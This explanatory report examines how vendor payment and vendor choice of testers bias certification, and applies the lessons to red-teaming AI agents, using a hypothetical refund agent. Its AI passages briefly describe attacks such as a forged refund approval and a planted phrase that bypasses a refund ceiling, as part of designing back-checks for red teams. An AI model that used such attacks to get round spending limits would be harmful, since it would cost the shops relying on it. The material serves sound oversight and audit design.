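A vendor can get its k results by hiring several testers, repeating one test or trying several configurations. The last case is more complicated because some configurations really are safer than others. A vendor might try ten combinations of filter, refund ceiling and instructions and submit the one that resists best. A tester can remove the part of the winner's lead that is due to chance by running fresh attacks on that combination and reporting only the second score. That score will be accurate for the winning combination but may be far too high for a shop that uses one of the other nine.

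Some AI developers have been able to select results in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers but does not certify them. Its operators let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

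Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. If those versions had differed only by chance, the best would have beaten the average by about two standard deviations. The researchers could not measure what Meta gained because they could not see the private scores. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's view of the leaderboard's operators.

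### Why a vendor might choose a strict certifier

In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) explain why some vendors choose strict certifiers over lenient ones. They mainly apply the model to the owner of a technology who wants a standards body to endorse it. Certifiers in the model differ in how much weight they give to the owner's profit relative to the users' benefit. The owner picks a certifier, the certifier learns the technology's hidden quality and decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it. Users know how lenient the certifier is, so a stricter certifier's endorsement persuades them more, though it is harder to get. The owner therefore picks the most lenient certifier whose endorsement will still convince users to adopt the technology.

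An example with invented figures shows how lenient that certifier can be. Suppose a shop that knows only the refund agent's price and advertised features expects to lose $2,000 a year by using it. The agent's hidden quality could add or subtract up to $10,000, with every value in that range equally likely. If the certifier rejects only the worst fifth of such agents, the rest have an average hidden quality of $2,000, which is just enough for the shop to adopt one. If the shop expected to lose $6,000, the certifier would have to reject 60 per cent. In both cases the shop only breaks even on average, so half of the approved agents leave it worse off, even if it fully understands the certifier's bias.

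The owner of a weaker technology also makes more concessions to users, such as cheaper licences. For the refund agent, a concession might be a lower default refund ceiling. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) tested these predictions on nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies that favoured technology owners did demand fewer concessions, and more mature technologies tended to go to them. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where owners had a real choice. The study found correlations among technology standards and did not examine safety certificates.

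Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, reach a different result by letting the seller set its price after the test. In their model, the seller knows whether its product is good, the testers are equally expert but differ in toughness, and buyers see both the toughness of the test and the outcome. The seller picks either the toughest test available or the softest. It picks the toughest when buyers start out sceptical and have little information of their own. A pass then allows a much higher price, while a failure does limited damage because buyers know that good products often fail.

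That could describe a start-up selling an unfamiliar kind of AI agent, and the prediction is the most hopeful in this literature. But it holds only if buyers can see how tough the test was and the vendor cannot hide a failure. AIUC-1's testing requirements set no pass mark, so a shop would struggle to judge the test's toughness.

### What can discipline a paid tester

Much of a tester's L comes from losing other clients. Suppose each client is worth $300,000 and a scandal drives away half of them. A tester with 20 clients would lose $3 million, exactly what the inequality requires when p is 5 per cent and q is 0.5. A tester with three clients would lose only $450,000 and would do better to write the false pass. Vendor payment is therefore less dangerous when the tester is large and no single vendor dominates its income. However, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was large, and the risk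 of ruin did not keep it out of trouble. It lost nearly everything after its client Enron collapsed, a downfall that Bolton and colleagues cite as a severe punishment for a certifier. The people who sign a report may bear only a small part of the firm's loss, or may not expect anyone to find out.

Legal liability also raises L. American rating agencies had won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech, so they seldom had to pay for investors' losses. A contract that limits a tester's liability to its fee would give the tester similar protection.

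Sophisticated buyers reduce the gain from a lenient report. Investors ignore a rating agency that they know always reports good news, and an issuer then has no reason to pay for its rating. A bank with its own red team might likewise ignore an AI vendor's certificate if it knew the tester passed everyone, and it might also expose a false pass. Small shops are less able to do either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot directly assess their quality and must judge it from scores. If most of a vendor's customers are in that position, their scepticism is unlikely to keep the tester from being lenient.

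### What the theory predicts for each remedy

Most proposed remedies change one term in the honesty inequality or reduce the number of results from which a vendor can choose.

| Remedy | Predicted effect | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | Raise p | A second tester who receives the same unrepresentative configuration will repeat the first one's mistake |
| Liability or a deposit | Raises L | Little effect if exposure is very unlikely |
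| Assignment by someone other than the vendor | Lowers q towards zero | The vendor still controls access and configuration |
| Payment before the test | Stops the current fee from depending on the result | The tester still wants future business, and the vendor can still pick the best report |
| Publication of every result | Ends selection among finished tests | Vendors can sound out testers informally first |
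| More competing testers | Can raise q, since the vendor can switch more easily, and gives it more results to choose from | A lenient tester can win business from a strict one |

The most surprising prediction of Bolton and colleagues' model is that two competing honest agencies serve investors less well than one honest agency if enough investors are trusting, because the issuer has more chances to find a good rating and can drop a bad one. Two honest agencies are still better than a single dishonest one. The best arrangement in the model requires the issuer to buy ratings from both agencies, because neither then gains by flattering the issuer and investors see all the available information. In certification, the equivalent would be two compulsory testers who both publish.

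An agency paid in advance may do as little work as possible. In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront for their initial analysis of certain securities. Bolton and colleagues calculate that upfront fees combined with compulsory disclosure would remove both inflated ratings and ratings shopping, but they also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods so that the agencies don't cut back on effort. A red-teamer with a guaranteed fee could likewise run a stock list of jailbreaks and do nothing more. Assigning testers to vendors could cause the same problem, unless whoever assigns the work rewards testers for finding flaws.

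Designers of AI systems have started to experiment with deposits. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a scheme in which auditors vote on whether add-ons for AI agents are malicious. An auditor who votes wrongly forfeits a stake larger than the normal reward, and the reward is larger than any bribe in the model, so honest voting is the only stable strategy. However, the scheme rewards votes that match the consensus, so it works less well if most auditors miss the same attack. It also assumes a limit on the bribe, and a vendor with a large launch at risk may offer more.

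Restricting the vendor's choice does not help in every model. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a technology is mildly attractive to users, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the technology is attractive. Both results depend on users knowing how biased each certifier is. A shop that sees only a badge does not know this, which strengthens the case for regulation, or at least for fuller disclosure.

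Another option is to change who pays the tester. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and business customers. An insurer wants an accurate account of risk if it pays the claims, but AIUC itself apparently does not pay them. A levy removes the direct link between one vendor's money and one tester's income, but it lowers q only if vendors can also no longer choose the tester. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these arrangements yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

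## What field experiments and inspection records show about who pays the tester

The strongest evidence on changing who chooses and pays a tester comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants kept hiring their own auditors, while others had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned, paid and checked. Other researchers have studied the same conflict of interest in the laboratory and in inspection records for cars, factories and websites. None of these studies involved red-teaming or AI.

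### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every plant with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to audit them. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

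Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, despite strict formal rules. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Plants that disclosed a fee paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors presumably never took all the measurements.

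The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these private audits. The 240 control plants carried on as before. The 233 treatment plants got a package of changes:

- Random assignment: the researchers picked the auditor, and the plant could not choose another.
- Fixed pay from a central pool: the auditor received about $900 per audit from money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
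- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. These colleges could not audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
- Pay for accuracy, from the second year: the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

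Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also visited a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning and lost no money if their figures were wrong. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

### What the back-checks found

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulates, a harmful air pollutant. In the back-checks, the share was 59 per cent. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

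| Share of readings | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the limit, auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, auditors' reports | about 85% | about 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, back-checks | 56% | about 62% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut the gap between reports and back-checks from 29 percentage points to about 5, removing roughly four-fifths of the false passes. Auditors still placed far too many particulate readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

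The auditors must have caused most of the gap, but advance notice may have caused some of it. Auditors arranged their visits ahead of time, whereas the back-checkers arrived unannounced, so a plant could have run its filters harder on the day of the audit. An honest auditor would then have reported a figure that was true only of that day, just as a red team might if it tested an unrepresentative configuration. Advance notice can't explain most of the gap, because plants in the treatment group also knew their audit dates and most of the gap disappeared there anyway.

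The reform also changed how the same firms behaved, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, firms that worked under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty control plants account for part of that difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk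 of punishment if a report was accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. By analogy, an honest red-team report will make a product safer only if the certifier is willing to refuse the certificate.

### Which part of the reform did the work

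Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much any one part contributed. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the plant. Back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, because plants would still hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

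Some results give clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The researchers can attribute this jump to the bonus only if nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the same time, but the number of audit firms working at treatment plants also rose that year, from 18 to 27. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they had begun to expect checks there too.

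In terms of the honesty inequality, the reform reduced the chance that an auditor would lose business for being honest and raised the chance that a false report would be caught. The result supports the theory but does not show which change a certifier should make first. An AI certification scheme that added back-checks but let vendors keep choosing their testers might not achieve the improvement seen in Gujarat.

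The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Bias without dishonesty

The honesty inequality describes a tester who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, a tester may go easy on a vendor while believing its own report is fair.

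*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this kind of bias. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous bookkeeping cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those assigned to the investor. The auditors had no real client and no money at stake. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form mentioned auditor bias and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference could have been due to chance.

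The second experiment used 112 members of the public, in groups of four. Two negotiated the sale of a fictional company, and each had an agent who advised on its value. The agents then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter saw. They earned a bonus if it came close to independent experts' estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

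Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's result and some hoped for future business. These arrangements did not significantly affect the private valuations. But the experiment had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The third experiment gave every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The bias appeared again, and a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client beforehand did not significantly increase it.

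These results suggest that a central pool and a flat fee may not be enough if the tester still thinks of the vendor as its client. The Gujarat auditors did respond to better incentives, but many had probably been knowingly reporting false numbers. Measuring particulates also requires less judgement than valuing a company. Red-teaming involves both kinds of task. Whether the refund agent sent the money is a matter of fact, but deciding how serious the flaw is, or whether a shop without the filter is a realistic case, takes judgement. A certifier could reduce bias in those judgements by making the tester answer to the certifier or to buyers, much as half the auditors in the first experiment answered to an investor.

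### Car owners who choose their inspector

Such experiments are rare, so researchers also look for leniency in inspection records. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle-emission tests from 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Many were garages that hoped to earn far more from later repairs than from the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year.

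The researchers tested whether stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, controlling for make, model, age, mileage, year and neighbourhood. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The researchers estimate that, over the four years, competition at this range accounted for at least 39,000 passes that should have been failures.

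Two further comparisons make it less likely that areas with many stations had higher pass rates for innocent reasons. First, 442 stations tested only their own organisation's fleet, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Second, one rule made cheating easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets some of its diagnostic indicators. Cars built before 2001 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

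New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few loyal customers and could not attract more by cutting their prices. A young red-teaming firm could face similar pressure, although it can offer a discount.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from patterns in the pass rates because they did not observe each car's true emissions. They also did not assign competitors at random, and they say their results do not definitively establish cause. Still, the pattern fits the credit-rating models' prediction that competition between paid judges can make their verdicts less reliable.

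### Who finds fewer violations in factories

Multinational companies often send private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards.

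Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which controls for lasting differences between factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before.

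Teams also recorded about 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course their best-trained member had taken, so four extra courses would roughly offset the drop in recorded violations when the supplier paid. All-female teams recorded 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7 per cent more. Unannounced audits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

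Nobody repeated these audits to establish how many violations each factory actually had, so a lower count could mean that the auditor was lenient or that the factory had improved since the last visit. Improvement is the less likely explanation because the researchers allowed for the usual decline in violations from one audit to the next, and the auditing company told them that a factory's record did not determine who paid. Neither point rules it out. The study also cannot show whether returning auditors missed problems because they looked in the same places as before or kept quiet because they had grown friendly with the managers.

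The finding on returning auditors gives certifiers a reason to rotate red teams, but rotation also loses useful knowledge. A tester who attacked the refund agent last quarter already knows how its payment tools work and which repairs looked hasty. Certifiers could keep one experienced member and replace the rest, but the study counted a team as returning if it had any returning member, so it offers no evidence that partial rotation would help.

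### Websites that bought a trust seal

A lax certifier can also attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman's summary of the research, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, compares more than 500,000 popular sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for site traffic.

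Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than one people already trust, and a certifier that checks little will let it through. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides' figures could be right. If all the rejected applicants were untrustworthy, about 17 per cent of applicants were untrustworthy. TRUSTe would have removed most of them, but the sites it certified would still have been less trustworthy on average than the sites that never applied.

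The comparison does not show that getting a seal made any site worse. It also does not isolate the effect of payment, because it includes no similar seal that someone else paid for. SiteAdvisor's ratings are also open to question as a measure of the seal, because they covered safety more broadly, while TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy. A site could therefore deserve its seal and still be dangerous. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

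A comparison of certified and uncertified AI agents could therefore mislead in either direction. It would make the scheme look more effective than it is if careful vendors were more likely to apply, and less effective if vendors with something to hide were more likely to apply.

### Where experiments and records agree

The Gujarat experiment gives the best evidence of cause, but it tested only one package of reforms in one industry. The records cover far more inspections in more places, but they don't rule out other explanations. The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly on the effects of who pays the inspector and who chooses one. In Gujarat and in the supplier factories, auditors reported fewer problems when the company under inspection paid them. In New York, pass rates rose with competition only at stations whose customers could go elsewhere.

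The effects differ greatly in size: 29 percentage points of false compliance in Gujarat, 8 per cent fewer violations in the factories and, in New York, extra passes equal to about 2 per cent of failures. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but oversight may explain part of the contrast. In Gujarat, the regulator barely reviewed the audits it received. New York's motor-vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert checks of its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. If oversight is the reason, vendor-pays certification of AI products could work tolerably well under close supervision and very badly without it.

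### Why a red team is harder to check than a pollution auditor

A pollution back-check works because a chimney emits a certain amount of dust whether or not anyone measures it. Two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings, and a large, repeated difference suggests that one of them is not telling the truth. Red-teaming has no comparable quantity to measure again. If a second team gets a refund with a forged approval and the first team's report doesn't mention that attack, the first team may have tried it and been unlucky, not thought of it, or found the flaw and left it out.

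Bad luck alone can explain many misses, since an attack that works only occasionally may well fail fifty times in a row. Punishing a tester for one such miss would be unfair. Lack of skill is a better reason to withdraw accreditation, but it calls for training more than for a penalty. Leniency can look exactly like lack of skill, because a tester that wants to please a vendor can stop early or stick to attacks it expects to fail, without falsifying anything.

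A statistical sign of cheating in Gujarat, results bunched just on the passing side of the limit, could also be useful in red-teaming. If a certifier sets a numerical pass mark, such as resisting 95 attacks out of 100, it can look for testers with suspiciously many results just above it. Some bunching would be innocent, since vendors repair their products until they pass, but a tester with much more bunching than its competitors would still deserve a closer look.

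### What a back-check of an AI red team would need

A back-check would first need to test the same product, so the vendor would have to preserve the whole tested configuration until the second team had finished. Otherwise the vendor could attribute any difference in results to an update. The second test should follow quickly, because the configuration may be difficult to preserve if the vendor rents its model from a supplier that can change or withdraw it.

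A back-check would also need a complete log of the first team's attempts, which the certifier should collect before anyone knows whether the back-check will take place. For the forged approval, the log would show whether the first team tried the attack, how often, and whether money moved. A successful attack that appears in the log but not in the report is strong evidence of leniency. If the log contains no attempt, the certifier can ask whether a competent tester should have thought of the attack.

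The second team should have at least as much skill and time as the first and should not be competing for the vendor's business. The engineering colleges in Gujarat met the second condition because the rules barred them from that part of the market. An AI scheme could require back-checkers to give up certification work for a few years, though this might make good ones hard to recruit.

Planting flaws would come closer to giving the certifier a known true value to check the tester's findings against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For the refund agent, the certifier could have a weakness added to the test copy, such as a phrase that bypasses the refund ceiling, without telling the tester. Someone at the vendor would probably have to help and could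 tip off the tester. An artificial flaw may also be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so a good score would show that the tester made an effort but not that it would find every flaw.

Certifiers should judge testers on many such results. If a diligent team has a 64 per cent chance of finding each planted flaw, it would find about 13 out of 20 on average. It would find eight or fewer in only about one in 40 such series, and five or fewer in less than one in 2,000. Small firms may take years to build a record that long. At a back-check rate of 20 per cent, a firm with ten engagements a year has an 89 per cent chance of at least one back-check, while a firm with three has a 49 per cent chance. The certifier could check new and small testers more often.

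Testers should also be rewarded or penalized based on the results. A bonus for every reported flaw would encourage them to pad their reports with trivial ones, so it would be better to reward them for finding planted flaws and for serious findings that the second team can reproduce. Losing future assignments might work as a penalty, provided the tester cannot make up the loss by selling directly to vendors.

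To find out whether the preserved copy resembles what customers use, the second team would have to attack a deployed configuration as well as repeat the test on the copy. It would need a customer's permission and would give the vendor no warning, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat visited plants unannounced. If an attack failed on the preserved copy but worked at a shop that had switched off the filter, the first team's report could still be accurate, but the certifier would need to narrow the certificate's scope or order a new test.

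## Vendors retuning products during the test: the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations

A back-check works only if the product stays the same between the two tests. In the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, a public test of security software, vendors may change their products partway through and ask for another attempt. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs cybersecurity programmes, some for the US government. Since 2018, its staff have imitated known hacking groups to test products that vendors submit voluntarily. The published rounds are an unusually long record of an outside team dealing with vendors over product settings, although MITRE does not certify products or rank vendors, and the test does not cover AI agents.

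Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems. An EDR system runs on a company's computers, records what programs do, alerts security analysts to suspicious activity and can block an attack. Its owner can adjust its sensitivity. A very sensitive system catches more attacks but overwhelms analysts with false alarms, much as the refund agent's input filter stops some fraud but also blocks honest complaints.

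### The days of a test

MITRE first picks an attacker and plans an intrusion from what is publicly known about that group's methods. It describes each move using ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls this a kind of open-book test because MITRE announces the threat in advance. But in MITRE's *Dark Reading*, an extract from a press interview, the evaluations' technical lead, Lex Crumpton, says that vendors "don't know which techniques we are going to choose" from those listed in a scope document.

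The vendor then installs its product on MITRE's test network. According to Kaspersky, a security vendor, the product should start with its default settings. The 2023 test had 19 steps, with 143 sub-steps, and lasted four days, according to Cynet, another vendor. On the first two days, MITRE ran one attack scenario a day to see what the product detected. On the third day, after the vendor had changed the configuration, MITRE repeated steps the product had missed. The fourth day tested protection, meaning whether the product blocked the attack. During the detection days, MITRE lets the attack run to the end, because a product that blocked the first move would never face the later ones.

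The 2024 round kept this order. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, an analyst firm that advises technology buyers, says that vendors could use the retest day to add detection rules, collect more data or change the user interface. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* notes that the retests were optional.

CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, a vendor's guide to the 2020 round, describes two kinds of change. In a detection logic change, the product missed an attack, and the vendor learned what the attacker had done, wrote or adjusted a rule and asked MITRE to attack again. In a data source change, the vendor believed the product could already detect the attack but a function was not fully switched on. A detection after a data source change is better evidence of what a well-run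 installation could do, because one after a logic change mainly shows that the vendor can write a rule for an attack it has just seen.

MITRE also takes feedback from vendors after the test. The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE Engenuity, the subsidiary that used to run the evaluations, puts the feedback stage between processing the results and publishing them.

### How MITRE records a changed configuration

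For each sub-step, MITRE records how fully the product detected the attacker's action. The lowest level above a complete miss is telemetry, which means the product logged the event but did not flag it as malicious. The highest is technique, which means the product raised an alert that explained both why and how the attacker acted. MITRE adds the label "configuration change" if the detection appeared only after the vendor modified the product, and "delayed" if it came late.

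A reader can therefore separate what a product detected on arrival from what it detected after retuning. The summary figures do not make that separation, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, found when they analysed the first four rounds. A product that needed a configuration change for every alert would get the same totals as one that needed none. The researchers propose a quality score to bring out the difference:

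quality = sub-steps detected without either label ÷ all sub-steps detected

Suppose two products face 100 sub-steps. The first detects 80 with its original settings and another 15 after its vendor changes them, while the second detects 95 with its original settings. Both detect 95 in total, but the first has a quality score of 84 per cent and the second 100 per cent. In the 2020 round, the real scores ranged from about 60 per cent, for OpenText and Deep Instinct, to nearly perfect, for SentinelOne and two others. Some techniques depend heavily on how a particular network is set up, and in 2022 only four of the 30 products could detect these without extra effort. The score counts late alerts and changed settings together, so readers cannot tell from it how much retuning alone contributed.

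Vendors have often advertised simpler numbers. CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent detection across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps. Shen and colleagues counted 22 that CrowdStrike's product missed and another 88 that it logged without raising an alarm. According to TechSpective (2025), every well-known vendor finds some way to claim victory each year.

Some vendors advertise results achieved without retuning, which suggests that the label has commercial value. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) withdrew from the test, it said that its product had identified every technique in the previous two rounds without delays or configuration changes. A vendor would have little reason to advertise this if MITRE had published only the final totals.

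### Alerting on almost everything

The label covers only changes made after the test begins, so a vendor that chose unrealistic settings beforehand would not get one, even if no customer would ever use those settings. Vendors are supposed to start with default settings, but Forrester lists unrealistic ones among the likely explanations when a vendor claims 100 per cent. Using unrealistic settings is milder than sending testers a specially altered product, as some antivirus companies have done, but it can mislead buyers in the same way.

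Before 2024, the unrealistic setting that helped vendors most was one that raised an alert at almost anything. Ordinary staff also use many of the techniques in ATT&CK. Forrester's example is opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands, which either an attacker or an administrator might do. A product that alerts every time will always catch the attacker, and MITRE did not publish the number of false alarms.

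Suppose 100 malicious events are mixed in with 10,000 harmless ones. A product that alerts on everything catches all 100, but only about 1 per cent of its alerts are genuine. A more selective product catches 85 and raises 50 false alarms, so 63 per cent of its alerts are genuine. Most security teams would want the second product, yet the old results would have shown 100 detections for the first and 85 for the second. Forrester reports that some vendors issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario, and ESET, one of the participants, mentions dashboards that sometimes held millions of detections.

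### What MITRE changed in 2024

MITRE announced new measures in January 2024, three months before the deadline for vendors to sign up. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in the announcement (MITRE, 2024) that true and false positive rates "more accurately reflect the real-world performance of a tool".

The first was background noise. If the attacker is the only person active on a test network, even a product that flags almost everything raises no false alarms, because all the activity is part of the attack. MITRE therefore added harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as ordinary use of AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers. An oversensitive product would flag this activity by mistake.

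MITRE then counted those errors as false positives, so buyers could see how often a product was wrong as well as how often it was right. In the protection test, a false positive means the product blocked legitimate work, which can be worse for a customer than a needless alert.

The third measure was volume, the total number of alerts in each scenario, sorted into five levels of severity. A false-positive count would miss a product that raised 2,000 correct alerts about one intrusion, but an analyst would still have to read them. If a vendor excuses a large total by saying that most of the alerts were minor, buyers can check the claim against the severity levels. Sorting also required negotiation, because ESET's product uses different severity levels from MITRE's and the two had to agree on how to match them.

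MITRE Engenuity also removed telemetry as a category of detection. Vendors could no longer count events their products had only logged, so they had a reason to turn those events into alerts. The false-positive and volume figures discouraged vendors from doing this carelessly by exposing those who did.

ThreatDown, one of the 19 participants, says that its product raised 504 alerts while the average was more than 60,520. At one minute per alert, an analyst would need about eight hours to read 504 alerts and about 25 working weeks to read 60,520. The average may not reflect the typical product, since a few extreme ones could account for most of it. If one product had raised a million alerts, the other 18 would have averaged only about 8,300.

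The new measures did not stop vendors from fitting their settings to the test. According to Techzine, some responded to the added noise by raising alerts on all kinds of it, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. MITRE publishes its figures side by side and does not combine them into a score, so a vendor could advertise a high detection rate and leave buyers to discover the absurd number of alerts. How much an unrealistic setting hurt a vendor therefore depended on how many buyers looked at the full results, which Forrester found many security staff struggle to interpret.

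### Fewer vendors and almost perfect scores

Participation fell sharply over the same period. These figures come from Techzine:

| Round | Vendors | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

MITRE imitates different attackers each year and has changed its methods, so the averages are not directly comparable. The jump in 2025 also doesn't show that products suddenly improved. Techzine points out that weaker participants had left, which would raise the average even if the remaining products stayed the same.

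The products under test had also become broader. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that most vendors used to enter only their EDR tool, but in 2025 they combined several tools. Trend Micro, for example, used four modules, covering endpoint security, network security, cloud security and managing exposure to attack. The result may be accurate for customers who run all four, but it is much less informative for those who bought only the endpoint module.

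The extra measures revealed differences that the detection rates did not show. Sophos announced that its product had detected 100 per cent of the sub-steps. But MITRE also ran a protection test in which every action was harmless, and Forrester reports that the products from Sophos, Cynet and Cybereason each blocked some of those actions. Sophos and Trend Micro also generated hundreds of alerts in the detection scenarios, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated a handful. Some of those hundreds of alerts may have been hidden from the analyst by default, and a handful can cover as much of an attack as hundreds do if the product groups related events into one case.

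MITRE's judgement of what is harmless was also limited. It dropped one protection test, in which an attacker tampered with a login system's trust settings, because the attack was too hard to tell apart from legitimate administration.

### Why Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left

Microsoft announced on 13 June 2025 that it would not take part in that year's evaluations, although it had used its results to promote its product six months earlier. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) collected several other explanations.

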